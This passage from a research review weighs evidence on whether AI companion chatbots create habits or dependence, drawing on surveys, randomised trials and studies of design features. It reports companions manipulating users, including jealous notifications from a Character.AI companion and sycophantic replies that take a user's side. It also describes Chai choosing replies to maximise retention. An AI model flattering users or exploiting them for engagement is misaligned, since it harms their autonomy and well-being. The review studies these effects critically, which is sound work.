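A third survey would help explain the 0.43 figure. Suppose, for simplicity, that this is the plain correlation between the first two surveys. If it reflects a fixed trait plus some random variation, the first survey should predict the third as well as it predicted the second. If each year's use depends only on the year before, the first survey's correlation with each later survey should be smaller than the last.

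| Years after the first survey | Fixed trait | Each year depends only on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Even with a third survey, researchers might not be able to tell habit from a fixed trait, because a strong habit would look just as stable if the person's home stayed the same. They would also need to measure directly how automatic the use is and ask who had moved house or changed jobs, since such changes remove familiar cues.

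The results are weak evidence against the idea that a lasting need for company kept people on Character.AI, because those who came mainly for company were no more likely to stay than other users. A need for entertainment or escape may still have kept people there. The two questions about routine also make habit plausible, though they don't measure automaticity.

### Who dropped out

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, mostly because the researchers could no longer reach them. About 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. About nine in ten of the roughly 478 people still on Prolific took part again.

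Users who returned still differed from those who didn't. Each standard deviation of intensity of use at the start was associated with 37% lower odds of returning, with other characteristics held constant. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The follow-up therefore underrepresents the intense users who matter most to the claims about habit.

Dropout also makes the averages misleading. Average agreement that chatbots had become part of the daily routine fell from 4.45 to 3.93 on a 7-point scale, but the first figure covers all participants and the second only those who came back, so individual users' routines may not have weakened.

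Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to account for participants who did not return. They used each person's first survey responses and number of completed Prolific tasks to estimate that person's chance of returning. With these estimates, they adjusted the main results for unmeasured factors that influence both returning and chatbot use.

The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect how they use chatbots. The number of completed tasks seems to be that variable here, and it strongly predicted returning. It isn't ideal, because people who spend hours a day on paid surveys may also spend an unusual amount of time alone at a computer, which could affect their chatbot use. The correction probably reduces the bias, but nobody can check by how much.

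### Well-being and time with other people

Participants also answered six questions about their well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others. Starting intensity did not directly predict well-being a year later. However, people with higher intensity at the follow-up had slightly lower well-being at that point (−0.08), even after the researchers adjusted for starting well-being.

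The researchers combined two links into an indirect effect. Starting intensity predicted later intensity (0.42 in this analysis), and later intensity was associated with lower well-being (−0.08). The product is about −0.03. On the 7-point well-being scale, that is at most about a twentieth of a point for each standard deviation of starting intensity, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

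The second link compares answers from the same questionnaire, so it can't establish whether heavier use or lower well-being came first. Someone who lost a job in the spring might feel worse by summer and also chat more, even if the chatbot had no effect on their mood. Zhang and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by combining the two intensity scores in different proportions to approximate use at points during the year. The association with well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave the first survey more weight.

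The researchers also tested social displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. People who used chatbots more intensely at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of intense use on well-being of about −0.02.

The abstract of *Living with AI Companions* overstates the role of lower in-person contact when it says this "mainly explained" the links with well-being. The part of the link between intensity and well-being that was not explained by contact was −0.06, more than twice the part that was, although it was no longer statistically significant. Among the 331 continuing users, the unexplained part was −0.11 and remained significant.

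A bigger problem for the displacement account is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up. Displacement means that people saw others less after they began using chatbots more. Someone who had always seen few people, and turned to Character.AI for that reason, would have given the same answers.

### Loneliness in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year, which makes the order of events clearer. Participants did not have to be companion app users. "Social" use included asking a chatbot for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). Between 26%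 and 30% of participants reported some social use at each survey.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt in the past four months and a broader set of questions about social connection, which changes more slowly.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes: more isolated people used chatbots more | Yes: more use predicted more isolation |
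| Social connection | Yes: less connected people used chatbots more | No significant effect |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she would expect chatbot use to affect feelings of isolation before it changed a person's whole self-image. That is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but the evidence for the harmful effect still comes from a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

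The researchers asked about events such as breakups or moving home, which could make people both lonelier and keener to use chatbots. None of these events predicted a rise in chatbot use. Smaller troubles, like falling out with a friend, could still have affected both loneliness and chatbot use.

According to Hedrih, average chatbot use stayed about the same over the year. If loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, use might be expected to climb. Perhaps this cycle is weak, or some people cut back as others increased their use.

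The effect of loneliness on chatbot use is also evidence about whether that use is habitual. Someone who talks to a chatbot more as they become lonelier seems to be responding to a need, whereas a bedtime habit should continue however lonely the person is. But if loneliness has itself become the cue for the habit, habitual use would also rise with loneliness.

Other follow-up studies disagree about whether chatbots make people lonelier. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, and lonelier people tended to have lower well-being. The researchers did not find this indirect link between use and well-being, through loneliness, over time.

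PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness study finds* reports that one, three and five months after students began using Replika, they were less lonely than a comparison group. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signals of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. However, many of the users the Aalto team interviewed had turned to AI companions during grief, loneliness or a relationship breakdown, which could also explain the distress in such posts.

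Folk and Dunn's study offers the best evidence on ordinary social use because it measured both loneliness and chatbot use repeatedly. Its evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than its evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

### When interest fades

An early study that followed the same users found that they soon lost interest. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. According to Tilburg University, the participants were mostly students and talked to it every other day.

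After each conversation, participants rated things such as intimacy, empathy and their attraction to Mitsuku as a social partner. These ratings declined over the three weeks, and participants never came to feel much friendship toward the chatbot. Once the novelty of the first conversation had passed, they found Mitsuku predictable and enjoyed it less.

In the reward-learning equation, predictable replies reduce the prediction error but not the expected reward. Participants also enjoyed the conversations less, so the replies themselves had probably become less rewarding with repetition.

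Mitsuku's limitations make this likely. Social chatbots at that time usually followed scripts, repeated themselves and could not refer back to earlier conversations, as *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) explains. The paper analyzed 60 of the Mitsuku conversations and found that the chatbot asked more questions, while people revealed more about themselves and got little in return.

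The 2021 study is therefore a poor guide to today's companion chatbots. It also measured interest through ratings in scheduled conversations, so it doesn't show how many participants would have opened Mitsuku unprompted or when they would have stopped.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a newer chatbot to people who already used Replika or Character.AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, had no special personality and could draw on its earlier conversations with each person. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks and rated it using the same questions they had answered about their own companion.

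Ratings fell in the second week and then recovered. On a 7-point scale, participants felt less engaged with the new chatbot than with their own companion by 0.28 points in week one, 0.70 in week two, 0.58 in week three and 0.28 in week four.

Prior expectations and dropout may have affected the ratings, along with any fading interest or growing attachment. Participants who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new one highly, so their expectations seem to have carried over. By week four, 26 of the 110 had dropped out, and if they were the least impressed, their departure would have raised the average.

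In the study's last week, participants still rated the new chatbot 0.81 points lower than their own on questions such as whether it was irreplaceable, and 0.64 points lower on how restless they would feel without it. The researchers' conclusion that as few as four conversations could produce the kind of companionship people had with their own chatbots is therefore too strong. Four weekly conversations are also far too few to show whether a habit forms.

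The length of people's messages is another unreliable sign of interest. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a two-week test of an emotional support chatbot called PAIR. Participants used it about as often at the end as at the start, but their opening accounts of what was on their mind got 3.4% shorter each day, a drop of more than a third over the two weeks. Their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly, so they had apparently learned that they could type less and still get help.

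Frequency can also be misleading, because users who talk to a chatbot less often may be bored with it or may have settled into a friendship. The study of Replika users by Skjuve and colleagues, which *AI-RP* cites for the claim about routine, suggests that people may talk to a chatbot less once the relationship is stable and still value it.

### From tasks to emotional support

Some people begin with practical requests and later look for comfort, like the participant in Eom and Renner's interviews who started with a cookie recipe. The year-long Character.AI study found some movement in this direction. Of the 331 people who kept using chatbots, 173 described the relationship in companionship terms at first and 217 did later. Many also still saw the chatbot as a tool.

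Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied general-purpose chatbot use over a longer period in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They asked 300 users to request and donate their ChatGPT histories. The records contained 138,000 conversations and covered an average of almost two years per person, at roughly four or five conversations a week. Most of these conversations took place before anyone was invited to take part, so the study is unlikely to have influenced them.

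Over time, more participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, and those conversations grew longer. But Karnam and colleagues also found that the rate at which ChatGPT described itself in human terms doubled over the same period. Some users may have grown closer to ChatGPT through repeated use, while others may have responded to a friendlier model. The study included only people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations, so it leaves out those who tried it and lost interest.

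Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people usually come to use AI for emotional support through this drift. They compare it to friendship at work, where two colleagues work together for a while before one mentions something personal. Someone might ask a chatbot to help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who caused it and find the response comforting. The next time they are upset, they may go straight to the chatbot.

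The paper combines a review with an argument and reports no new study. Its main evidence that support from AI changes later preferences comes from the four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Among participants assigned to discuss personal matters every day, the preference for talking to an AI about personal issues rose by 11.6%, and the preference for talking to a human fell by 10.3%. Preferences shifted in the same direction among participants who could talk about anything.

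Participants assigned to non-personal topics hardly changed. This is a problem for the argument that task use leads to personal conversation, because their conversations most resembled ordinary task use. The participants who changed most had personal conversations because the researchers told them to. The trial supports the idea that personal conversations with AI make people more willing to have them, but it doesn't show that tasks lead to such conversations.

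In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) questioned 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which most had used AI for social and emotional conversations. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, later scored higher on problematic use.

Emotional use accounted for more of this link than frequency did. Even among people with practical motives, using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties accounted for almost all of the link. Suh and colleagues suggest that a drift towards emotional use could be a warning sign.

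However, the measures of emotional use and problematic use overlap. The study's adapted scale for problematic use includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, so people who use AI for their feelings will score higher almost by definition. The study also measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem before the year began. The result is a reason to ask heavy users what they use a chatbot for, but it is too early to treat emotional use itself as a sign of trouble.

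## Randomised trials of repeated chatbot use

Someone who uses a chatbot heavily may have been lonelier or less busy to begin with, so it is hard to tell from surveys what the chatbot changed. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so the groups start out alike on average. If one group later wants its chatbot more, and the gap is too large to be chance, the difference between the chatbots is the likely cause.

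Randomised trials are not well suited to studying habit, though, because researchers usually tell participants how often to talk to the chatbot and pay them to do it. The trials can show how 20 conversations affect people, but not how many participants would have returned after the first one without instructions or payment.

### How Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, as some addiction researchers think happens with drugs. They recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants had to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. A third had used AI for company or emotional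 support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily, so most were not regular companion users.

The researchers varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a bond. The models ranged from relationship-seeking AI, which acts warmly, claims to have feelings and tries to build a relationship with the user, to a model that was cold, formal and distant.

Both were versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose language model. As such a model processes a message, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a distant one, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector at one of the middle layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely:

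h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the model's original numbers at that layer, v for the steering vector, h′ for the adjusted numbers and λ for the strength of the adjustment. Each participant talked to a model with one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), which stayed the same all month.

The researchers steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be friendly, because users can override instructions. They simulated this by asking models to change their style halfway through a conversation. Models that were only instructed shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

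Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and flatter them. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a cold setting to 89% at a warm one, both more extreme than any used in the trial. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model's greater tendency to agree.

The trial also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made no clear difference to how much people liked the chatbot. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later.

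### Liking and wanting over 20 conversations

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, relationship-seeking models were rated 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

The gap in engagingness between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models narrowed over the month, and slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. Engagingness rose by 0.19 points a session for these models, or nearly 4 points over the month. It fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking models, or about 3 points.

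Conversations about emotional matters also became less appealing. They began 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about policy, but the gap shrank at a rate that would have closed it after about 12 sessions.

People liked the model most at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were somewhat put off at 1. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at 0.28, more than halfway to the setting people liked most.

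The main measure of wanting was how far participants agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher for relationship-seeking models than for relationship-avoiding ones. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster for the warmer ones (p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

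People who had talked to relationship-seeking models also scored 5.83 points higher, out of 100, on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Talking about emotional matters instead of policy raised this score by 7.5 points. Among people who had only one conversation, neither the chatbot's warmth nor the topic had a clear effect a month later, so these effects may require repeated conversations.

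At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported more sadness at parting than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9).

### Is this early dependence?

Kirk and colleagues also compared the direction in which each person's liking and wanting changed over the month. They measured liking by combining likeability and engagingness, and wanting by sadness at parting.

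| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person will show this pattern. When people discuss emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, rather than policy topics with a relationship-avoiding one, the estimate rises to one extra person in every 11.

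One in 23 is about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking models and 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones came to want the chatbot more and like it less. It seems unlikely that about a fifth of the people who spent a month talking to a deliberately cold chatbot were becoming dependent on it.

The table gives another reason for doubt. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of participants (41% of the 68%) would have shown both, but only 23% did, so liking and wanting tended to move together. This doesn't rule out a small group whose wanting had separated from liking, but the 23% can't be an estimate of its size.

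The timing of the rise in sadness is also a problem, because most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Unlike on the second Friday, participants answering on the fourth knew there would be no conversation on Monday, so anyone who had enjoyed the conversations might have felt sadder, even if they were no more attached than before. With only four weekly answers per person, a jump in the last one is enough to produce an upward trend.

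This objection doesn't apply to the difference between warm and cold models, since everyone faced the same ending. It also doesn't explain the results for reliance. The researchers measured reliance with questions about acting on the chatbot's advice and wishing to talk to it between sessions. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy. By the fourth week, the gap was 10 points, although emotional conversations had lost their early appeal.

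That is probably the trial's best evidence that wanting grew while liking faded. But the questions suit one group better than the other. Someone who has discussed trouble at work has more reason to take the chatbot's advice, or to want to talk about "problems or decisions" between sessions, than someone who has debated tax policy.

Nearly all of these measures are self-reported. Goodbyes are an exception, but people did not say goodbye significantly more often overall to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm models and also fairly high for the coldest. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies a single-conversation rate of roughly 28%. If more than a quarter of people say goodbye to a chatbot after one conversation, much of the 44% rate after a month probably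 reflects politeness or curiosity.

Even the comparison with the single-conversation group is uncertain, because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for and complete a month of daily conversations may be more interested in chatbots or more patient with them.

The trial also did not measure loss of control, another sign of dependence. Relationship-seeking models neither helped nor harmed people's emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). They improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

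People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial assigned topics at random, so this difference is fairly secure. It is less clear whether talking about policy helped or talking about feelings hurt. Kirk and colleagues think policy conversations probably helped and emotional ones had no effect, but this interpretation depends on the comparison with the single-conversation group.

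The trial's biggest limitation is its fixed schedule. Participants couldn't have extra conversations when they wanted them, and those who got bored would lose a bonus by stopping. The trial shows that a warm chatbot can make people somewhat sadder to leave it and keener on AI company in general. Whether those feelings would lead them to talk to it more often is unknown, so "early dependence" is too strong a description for now.

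Guingrich and Graziano describe another trial, a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used chatbots for social and emotional conversations and 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Steering made the model both warmer and more agreeable, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement alone in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone.

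People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot forgot each conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feeling understood declined. The two teams used different models and topics, and Kirk and colleagues combined understanding with a sense of connection, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results. Feeling understood is at least one kind of reward that can apparently last over a dozen conversations.

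Participants normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted. If each conversation had made the next one more attractive, the difference should have kept growing, at least for a while.

The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the effects may be smaller in everyday conversation.

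In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. But each conversation had only three turns. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models appealed most at the first meeting, so such a quick choice may overstate how many people would prefer the sycophantic chatbot after a month.

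### Time spent with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and let them continue for as long as they liked. Most didn't go far beyond the minimum. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, though one participant averaged nearly 28.

Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Because assignment was random, these differences show that the chatbot's design affected how long people used it. People may not have been keener to use the voice versions, because a spoken exchange can take longer than the same exchange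 in writing.

The effects on loneliness and dependence are less clear. In their March 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues report that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. But MIT's abstract for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which describes the same trial, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

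The null result is safer to rely on. Comparing only people who talked for the same amount of time can undo the benefit of randomisation, because the version of the chatbot affects how long people talk.

Suppose that 100 people use a chatbot by text and 100 by voice. In each group, 50 people have a bad month and become lonelier, and neither version affects this. The text users all stop after five minutes. It is easier to keep talking than typing, so the 50 voice users having a bad month continue for ten minutes, while the other 50 stop at five.

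| | Became lonelier, text | Became lonelier, voice |
|---|---|---|
| Talked for 5 minutes | 50 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| Talked for 10 minutes | nobody in this row | 50 of 50 |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In this example, voice seems to prevent loneliness completely among people who talked for five minutes, but it has no effect across everyone. The real trial was surely less extreme. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for things that happened during the month.

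In the imaginary example, longer use is also correlated with loneliness, even though using the chatbot made nobody lonelier. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to talk for longer finished the trial lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were small, and the largest was with dependence.

The researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so this part of the study is no better at showing causes than a survey that follows people over time. They also did not measure dependence until after a week of use, by which time some people could already have become more dependent.

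Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the trial as a whole. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes could have come from the holidays or the time of year, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

Fang and colleagues' results on personal conversations seem to disagree with Kirk and colleagues', but the two studies used different comparison groups. Fang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of time spent with the chatbot, people assigned personal topics were less emotionally dependent than people who could discuss anything. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance among people who discussed emotional matters than among people who had to debate policy. Fang's comparison group, unlike Kirk's, was free to talk about their feelings. People who choose to bring up something personal, such as a divorce, may well be more attached to the chatbot than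 people told to discuss a personal topic, such as what they are grateful for.

### Chatbots compared with word games and people

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The word games served as a comparison, to test whether a chatbot affects people more than another pleasant daily activity would. Of the 183 people, 155 finished. Both groups kept to the task, averaging 6.6 days a week.

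Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or people's reports of how the activity affected their relationships. People with mental health problems, low self-esteem or other signs of vulnerability did not report a greater impact than others. These results are evidence against large effects in either direction, but with fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. Most effects in the larger trials were much smaller.

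The one difference between the groups was that Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and again after two. They averaged about 1.95 on a 5-point scale, against about 1.5 for the word-game players. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify whose company. Some participants may have wanted more of Replika's, in which case that desire faded within three weeks.

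In another trial, reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a student they didn't know, or writing one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after texting Sam than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely.

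Both trials also show what people did once nobody was paying them to continue.

| Daily activity | Length of trial | Continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Word games | Three weeks | 62% |
| Replika | Three weeks | 22% |
| Texting another student | Two weeks | 33% |
| Texting Sam | Two weeks | 14% |

The student figures come from Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging*. The Replika and word-game rows count anyone who continued, even for a few days. Four weeks after the trial, 6 of the 65 Replika users who answered the follow-up survey were still using it, compared with 26 of 65 word-game players.

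Too few people kept going to suggest that two or three weeks of daily conversation makes most people want a chatbot badly. Students still carried on with Sam more often than with the journal, so it had some appeal. Texting a fellow student had the added advantage that the other person could write first, and ignoring a message from someone on your course is awkward.

None of these people had sought a companion, and most people who try an app at a researcher's request would probably never have become regular users. Fisher adds that the researchers told Sam not to press students to reveal personal things, whereas a commercial companion app may do more to create attachment. The results are good evidence that repeated use alone seldom creates a habit, but much weaker evidence about someone like Ruth, who chose Replika for herself.

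### Trials of stopping

Taking a chatbot away from people who already use it avoids this problem, because they chose to use it themselves. No published trial seems to have done this with users of companion apps, or to have randomly assigned people to different companion chatbots and let them decide how often to talk.

The closest trial is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT a message from any device. Most participants were not companion users. 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

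Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it. Participants in the two-week group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. Their overall well-being did not change significantly.

The loneliness result is believable but small. Participants knew which group they were in, so someone who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 26% did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

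The trial provides a check on the correlation that Fang and colleagues found between longer daily use and loneliness. If more minutes a day caused more loneliness, stopping should have reduced loneliness most among the heaviest users. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern. Instead, loneliness fell more among people who had opened their ChatGPT accounts earlier. The researchers suggest that AI had become a bigger part of these people's routines, although early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

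It is less certain how hard people found it to stop. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group kept to the rules throughout, with an $80 bonus for doing so. Even in the one-day group, about 8% failed. Some may have been unable to resist, but others probably needed AI to meet a deadline. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which may have removed the people most dependent on it.

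Two weeks after the trial, people who had stopped for two weeks reported spending less time on AI than those who had stopped for one day (0.43 standard deviations less). Their ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm this. The two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over a fortnight than before the trial, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Only about half of the participants shared their records, so a real reduction could have gone undetected. People may also have come to see themselves as lighter users but returned to their earlier habits.

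A return to earlier patterns of use would be consistent with habit, since blocking a website, like deleting an app, leaves the cue in place. It would also be consistent with the simpler explanation that ChatGPT is useful and people started using it again when they could.

Asking people about each urge to use a chatbot as it occurs could help to separate habit from a response to being upset. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 people in South Korea gave up AI models for four days and opened an online diary whenever they felt like using one, recording the situation and how they felt. The study was about work and had no comparison group. It also required at least five entries a day, so the number of entries can't show how often the urge arose. But researchers could use the same diary to find out whether companion users feel the urge at the same point every day, which would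 suggest a habit, or mainly when they are upset.

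## Product features that bring users back

A companion app can prompt people to use it by sending notifications, offering another version of a reply, or showing pleading messages when they try to leave. Companies that earn money from adverts, subscriptions or in-app purchases have a financial reason to build such features. Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns in each session, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the sixth, according to Smith and colleagues.

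Designers call some of these features dark patterns, a term the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) uses for deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. A feature can bring people back without being a dark pattern. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's name probably keeps more users than one that forgets it, and few people would call that manipulation.

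### Four features and how they are supposed to work

In 2025, M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon identified four features of chatbot interfaces that might encourage addiction, and linked each to earlier research on dopamine, gambling or social media.

| Feature | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|
| Notifications | A cue to open the app, which can also suggest that the chatbot cares about the user |
| Replies that differ each time | A variable reward, as with a slot machine |
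| Replies that appear at once, word by word | A signal that a reward is coming |
| Empathetic and agreeable replies | A social reward, because the user feels understood |

The classification is theoretical, and Shen and Yoon did not measure dopamine in chatbot users. Some features also have more ordinary explanations. For example, showing a reply word by word lets people start reading before the chatbot has finished, which is useful whether or not the display resembles a slot machine.

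Shen and colleagues later looked for design features in the 334 Reddit entries about compulsive use. Thirteen entries blamed agreeable replies and two blamed instant ones. The researchers report no similar match for notifications or varied replies, which is weak evidence against those two features because people may not notice everything that influences them. But 22 entries mentioned being able to tailor characters and scenarios, more than blamed either agreeable or instant replies, and a reward that users can specify in advance is nearly the opposite of an unpredictable one.

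For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman said she turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to take her side. If she described a problem with her boyfriend, it would tell her he was wrong.

When another woman went to visit her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One read "I could be better". She disliked the jealousy but was still in the relationship with the companion when the researchers spoke to her. Such messages can reach a user anywhere, so they may lead to more conversations without tying them to a regular time of day.

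### Choosing replies that keep users

The companion app Chai provides rare evidence from a company's own tests on live users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a chatbot that wrote four possible replies to each message. A second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw only the winner:

r* = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄}

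Here r₁ to r₄ are the four candidate replies, R(r) is the predicted chance that reply r will engage the user, and r* is the reply with the highest score. The scoring model learned from records of earlier conversations on Chai, so nobody had to rate replies by hand.

The researchers tested three definitions of an engaging reply: the user keeps talking after it, the user accepts it without pressing the button to generate a new one, or both. They gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for 30 days, and gave another group the chatbot without any selection. Day-30 retention is the share of users who talked to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

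| Replies chosen so that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% gain would mean that about 130 came back.

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Keeping a user talking for another ten minutes tonight does not necessarily bring them back next month, so a company that wants users to return could easily choose the wrong version if it measures only conversation length.

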